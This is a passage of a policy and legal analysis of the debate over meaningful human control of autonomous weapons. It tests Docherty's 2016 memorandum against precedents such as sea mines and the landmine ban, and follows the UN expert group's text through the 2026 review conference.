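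Pollution law is a fair model for the form of an obligation, but "control" means something different there than it does for weapons. A government controls pollution by keeping it within limits, mostly by regulating companies. Nobody has to approve each discharge, and some pollution remains lawful. The precedent therefore supports regulating autonomous weapons at least as well as it supports prohibiting them.

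Concern about control contributed to the bans on biological and chemical weapons. A 1969 report by the UN secretary-general called controllability "a most important consideration" in the use of these agents. Wind can carry them, migrating animals can spread germs, and chemicals can seep through soil and underground water. The UN General Assembly then voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, to declare their use contrary to international law, partly because their effects were "often uncontrollable and unpredictable". States agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

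In these cases, a human chooses the target but cannot control the weapon's effects afterward. With an autonomous weapon, the uncertainty lies in the choice of target, while the explosion itself may be small and predictable. Docherty tries to connect the two by writing that an autonomous weapon's effects are "potentially uncontrolled" because the machine makes the life-and-death decisions. The connection holds for a weapon that searches for targets over a wide area, since its user, like someone releasing a germ, cannot predict who will die, but not for a weapon confined to a known group of tanks. Lack of control was also not the only reason for these bans, since the prohibition on chemical weapons applies even when the gas would stay where the attacker released it.

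### Sea mines

Mines are a better comparison, because their users do not know who will set them off. The oldest rule Docherty cites, in *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), forbids unanchored contact mines unless they are built to become harmless within an hour after the person laying them "ceases to control them". She infers that states considered such mines unacceptably dangerous without human control.

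The wording supports her, but the rest of the convention does not. Governments allowed anchored mines, which would blow up any ship that touched them, to stay live while attached to their moorings, even though these mines are also "automatic". That term, War on the Rocks explains, means that the person who laid the mine has no direct control over it. In the preamble, the governments described an outright ban as impossible.

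Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), which summarizes a workshop of legal experts, explains how this compromise came about. Mines had damaged merchant shipping during and after the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. The leading naval powers wanted to ban them, especially unanchored ones, while emerging naval powers wanted to keep them. The one-hour limit let a warship drop mines behind it to escape a pursuer, but protected innocent ships that came by later.

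The same summary includes a point that complicates Docherty's argument. A mine that can distinguish between targets need not switch itself off when it breaks loose, because its users should have programmed it to attack only lawful targets. On this view, a machine's ability to discriminate can replace human control. Some modern mines wait on the seabed and release a weapon when a submarine meets their targeting criteria. These nearly fit the memorandum's description of a killer robot, yet states regard naval mines as lawful in themselves.

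Hague VIII is more useful as a model for regulation. It limits how long a drifting mine stays dangerous, requires warnings to shipping as soon as military needs permit, and obliges states to do their utmost to remove their mines after a war. Limits on an autonomous weapon's running time and search area would work similarly. Compliance is not assured, however. According to Just Security, Iran reportedly mined the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 from small boats in the dark, did not map the mines, and could not find them all afterwards.

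### The Claymore and its tripwire

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines designed to explode through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It does not cover a Claymore, a mine that throws fragments in one direction, when a soldier watches the ground in front of it and detonates it by remote control. A soldier who fits the same mine with a tripwire and leaves, so that whoever walks into the wire sets it off, breaks the treaty. Canada told the campaigners who monitor the treaty that in the permitted use a soldier "assesses the situation and makes a deliberate decision as to detonation".

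The landmine ban is the strongest precedent because it prohibits a weapon and separates lawful from unlawful use by whether a human decides to fire at the moment of the attack. It also partly solves the problem of the Harpy, whose hardware is the same whether or not its user has much control. Canada's legislation covers mines "designed, altered or intended" to be set off by a person, so it can reach a lawful mine that someone has converted with a tripwire. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise prohibit a particular configuration of a weapon, but this would be harder to enforce because an inspector can see a tripwire but not a software setting that the user can change before launch.

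The analogy has limits too. An autonomous weapon might be able to tell a soldier from a child, which a tripwire cannot do. Docherty describes landmines as "uncontrollable and thus indiscriminate", but "indiscriminate" would not apply to a machine that discriminated well. Landmines also go on killing long after a war, whereas a munition that destroys itself at the end of its flight would not. And the treaty leaves out mines designed to be set off by vehicles, although nobody controls those either, so lack of control was evidently not enough for a ban unless the weapon was also aimed at people. The precedent therefore fits the broader ban proposed in 2016 less well than the ban on machines that target people, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots proposed in 2019. Human Rights Watch acknowledged in 2020 that no single source of law was a complete model for a treaty.

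The mine ban is also losing members. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 countries signed it in December 1997, but Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have now left. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty during its war with Russia, which legal experts say the treaty does not allow. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. The distinction between the two kinds of Claymore is still clear, but several governments that fear Russia no longer accept it.

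## What governments said by 2016 and what they have agreed since

The precedents show that states can write rules about control, but not that they want one for autonomous weapons. For evidence that they do, Docherty counted what governments had said in the CCW talks of 2014 and 2015. She used only the statements on the UN's web page for the treaty, so her figures are minimums. The table compares the figures in Human Rights Watch's online version of the memorandum with the number of states Docherty names in the footnotes.

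| What states did | Figure in the text | States named |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned human control in 2014 | at least 9 | 9 |
| Mentioned human control in 2015 | at least 27 | 27 |
| Mentioned it in either year | almost 30 | 28 |
| Called human control necessary | at least 12 | 13 |
| Asked for further discussion of it | at least 18 | 16 |
| Called for a pre-emptive ban by November 2015 | 9 | 9 |

The memorandum's figure of 18 states on further discussion should be 16. Its footnote lists four states for 2014 and fifteen for 2015, but Ireland, Mexico and Switzerland appear in both years. The error makes little difference to the argument.

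The number of states that mentioned human control tripled in a year. Higher attendance does not explain the rise, because 87 states attended in 2014 and 90 in 2015, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016), an account of the April 2016 meeting written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. But a state can mention human control without supporting a requirement for it. Israel is among the 27 states that mentioned it, although it had called such a requirement unnecessary in November 2014. Docherty writes that most of the 27 either supported a requirement or were interested in exploring the idea, which combines two quite different positions. France is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council on her list.

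The footnotes also show little overlap between the states that called human control necessary and those that wanted a ban. Only the Holy See was among both the 13 in the first group and the nine in the second. Seven of those nine, including Cuba, Egypt and Pakistan, are not on the list of states that mentioned human control at all. Docherty argues that a call for a ban "amounts to a requirement of meaningful human control". That follows from her definition of the weapons, but a government can insist on control without wanting a ban. The Netherlands did so at the April 2016 meeting, saying it did not support deploying weapons without meaningful human control but could not support a moratorium either. The count is therefore poor evidence that states wanted the treaty the memorandum proposes, though it is fair evidence that they wanted to discuss control.

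### "Appropriate human judgment"

The United States and Israel preferred the phrase "appropriate human judgment". The American wording comes from the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires that the weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise such judgment over the use of force. In the memorandum, Docherty accepts that this phrase seems meant to express the same idea as meaningful human control. She prefers "control" because it is more likely to ensure that humans can reverse a machine's decision about a particular attack. She also notes that, up to March 2016, states had used "control" more often than "judgment".

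States' frequent use of a word is weak evidence that it is the right one, but Docherty's first reason rests on a real difference between judgement and control. A person can exercise judgement once, when designing a weapon or deciding to launch it, and have no control over what happens next. Someone who launches a Harpy has made a judgement, whether or not that amounts to control. Governments that want such weapons therefore have good reason to prefer "judgment", and the two words were still in dispute ten years later.

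Delegates from 94 countries attended the April 2016 meeting. Pakistan, which supported a ban, said that the term "meaningful human control" had gained some support but did not answer the technological, legal and moral questions. The United States was willing to discuss the term but repeated its own preference. In their recommendations, the delegates agreed that views on "appropriate human involvement" in lethal force were of "critical importance." The chair, Michael Biontino of Germany, called this a "rapprochement" between the two positions. Wareham calls the phrase awkward. It is also weaker than either original term, because it could cover a soldier who presses a button whenever a computer prompts him.

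The delegates also recommended that the December review conference consider setting up a formal group of experts. Five more countries (Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Nicaragua) called for a ban during the week, bringing the total to 14. These calls should not be credited to the memorandum. Algeria and Costa Rica spoke on the opening day, when the memorandum was published, and had presumably settled their positions beforehand. Delegates had already discussed meaningful human control in 2014 and 2015, so the memorandum did not introduce the idea to the talks.

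### The draft text of December 2025

The Group of Governmental Experts, which took over the talks in 2017, made slow progress on control. Its 2018 report noted that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report*. A year later the United States, France, Russia and Britain objected to every reference to human control and would accept only "consideration of the human element", as Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reported at the time. Docherty had counted France among the 27 states in 2015, so a state that mentioned control would not necessarily accept references to it later.

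In 2023 CCW members asked the Group to draw up, by consensus, elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and revised it after each round of talks. The November 2024 version would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate" human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In September 2025 delegates were still debating what that term meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

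By December 2025 the prohibition had gone. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) instead states, in paragraph 6 of its third part, that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. Paragraph 7 lists measures by which states "should" ensure it:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics;
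- effects that the users can adequately anticipate and control, with limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements;
- no significant change to the mission by the system itself without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

This is much more specific than anything in the memorandum. It resembles the operational limits that Docherty proposed in 2019, and a commander who launches a Harpy would have some definite questions to answer. The draft covers any system that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks, even if a human set the target's parameters beforehand. A government therefore could not exempt its weapons by arguing that programming them counts as control.

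But the draft requires looser control than the memorandum does. It would let a weapon carry out several engagements on its own if someone had limited their number, and it sets no figures for time or area. In January 2026 Human Rights Watch objected that the draft did not explicitly prohibit weapons without meaningful human control.

The objection concerns substance as well as wording. The draft prohibits weapons that nobody could use lawfully and weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) describes the second rule as reflecting the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. But the draft includes control only as a means of obeying the law, not as a duty in its own right. This leaves little room for the argument from dignity, which would apply even to a machine that never broke the law. The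 moral case appears mainly in the reference to "ethical considerations", which the draft does not explain.

### What states agreed in September 2026

In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later over 70 states supported negotiating on that basis, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This is better evidence than Docherty's 2016 count, because these states had endorsed a particular text and a next step, while many of the states she counted had only used a phrase. It was still not enough to start negotiations, because the Group decides by consensus.

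The Group met for the last time under its mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. In her statement, published in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Docherty urged delegates to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". She still wanted to prohibit systems that target people and to add references to human rights law, but said these changes could wait for negotiations. She called a mixture of prohibitions and regulations "a valuable framework", although in 2016 she had asked for a ban on the whole class of weapons.

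Her request about the word "human" concerned a point of substance. The chair had proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", and the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, records governments' reasons for their positions. Israel supported the change because the old phrase could easily be read as requiring continuous human control of a weapon in operation. Britain supported it because human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army may need. Greece preferred the old order but could accept the new one, since the text made clear that humans exercised the control.

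Delegates also disagreed about when humans must have control. One proposal would have required humans to remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this was impossible for air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. Phalanx poses the same difficulty for the memorandum's definition. The Red Cross said that the law of war requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. In 2015 it had reported broad agreement among states on a stricter requirement, that humans control the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets.

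The Group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed to it. Presenting the report the following week, In den Bosch said that it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). It also specifies how people exercise them and lists relevant measures. This was a considerable change after the objections of 2019, because four governments that had refused to accept the words "human control" in a report had joined a consensus on a text that requires both control and human judgement.

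They did not agree on what the requirement meant. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said a few hours before the adoption that it understood "control and human judgment" to set no legal standard beyond the existing law of war, and not to require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Under that reading, a state that already follows the law of war would not have to change anything. Russia told the later meeting that human control was important, but that each state should decide on its forms and methods. Crootof had warned in 2016 that states could accept the same words and interpret them differently.

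The report is clearer about which weapons it covers. It describes a system that can find, choose and attack a target, and thereby kill people, without a human operator intervening. In den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed for. The maker of an automatic gun capable of killing people therefore could not exempt it by saying that it was meant for use against missiles. He also distinguished between a class of targets, from which the weapon chooses, and a specific group that the attackers have chosen, such as a particular formation. The Harpy appears to fall within the definition because its users send it against radars as a class, but a weapon sent against one known column of tanks may not. Article 36 made a similar distinction in 2016 with its example of a commander and a group of fighting vehicles.

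Aurel Sari criticizes this definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts required the parts of a system to be "functionally integrated", while the final report requires only that they operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to say in advance which equipment makes up the autonomous weapon. Read literally, the definition could cover a sensor that might never contribute to an attack, and states might then have to review its legality as if it were a weapon. The memorandum does not address this problem, because Docherty treats a weapon as a single machine.

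The December draft had told states to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. In den Bosch removed a paragraph on this subject, which was the most important change that week for the memorandum's proposal. According to a United Nations transcript of 3 September, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. The paragraph was the closest the draft came to a ban on development and production, though it was much narrower.

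Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text, but concluded in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that it was still a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### The November decision

The treaty's members then had to decide at their review conference in November 2026 whether to begin those negotiations. Austria wanted them to, and argued that another mandate to deliberate would not settle any of the outstanding issues. Britain was less specific, asking for a new mandate that could "command broad support". The Red Cross wanted a legally binding instrument, and the ICRC (2026) argued in a working paper that August that the instrument should ban systems that target people. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions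 or prohibitions and wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion. Turkey did not want the Group's work to become a step towards a binding instrument. The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

The conference did not agree to negotiate a new protocol. It gave the experts until 2028 to draft a document and left them to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). That article dates the decision to 20 November, while The Science Diplomat dates it to 21 November.

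States are still far from the memorandum's first recommendation, a binding international ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. They have agreed to draft a document but have not agreed that it will be binding. The text they are starting from mainly concerns use, and In den Bosch removed its paragraph on manufacture. Drafters could restore that paragraph, and he said when he removed it that the subject might return in future negotiations. Even so, the most that supporters can reasonably expect from these talks is a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Docherty and Human Rights Watch have moved towards that position since 2016.

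The second recommendation was for national laws or policies with similar prohibitions. The Dutch policy of 2016 partly met it by opposing deployment of weapons without meaningful human control. If every state chooses its own forms of control, as Russia proposes, many governments could adopt national policies that prohibit nothing they plan to build. Austria warned in September that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law.

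Governments that want a binding treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW. Wareham pointed out in 2016 that governments had done this twice, for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW had failed to deal adequately with either weapon. More than 70 states would be a substantial group to start with. Russia has said that discussing the subject in another forum would be counterproductive. A treaty made that way would also not bind the United States, which makes Phalanx, or Israel, which makes the Harpy, unless they joined it.
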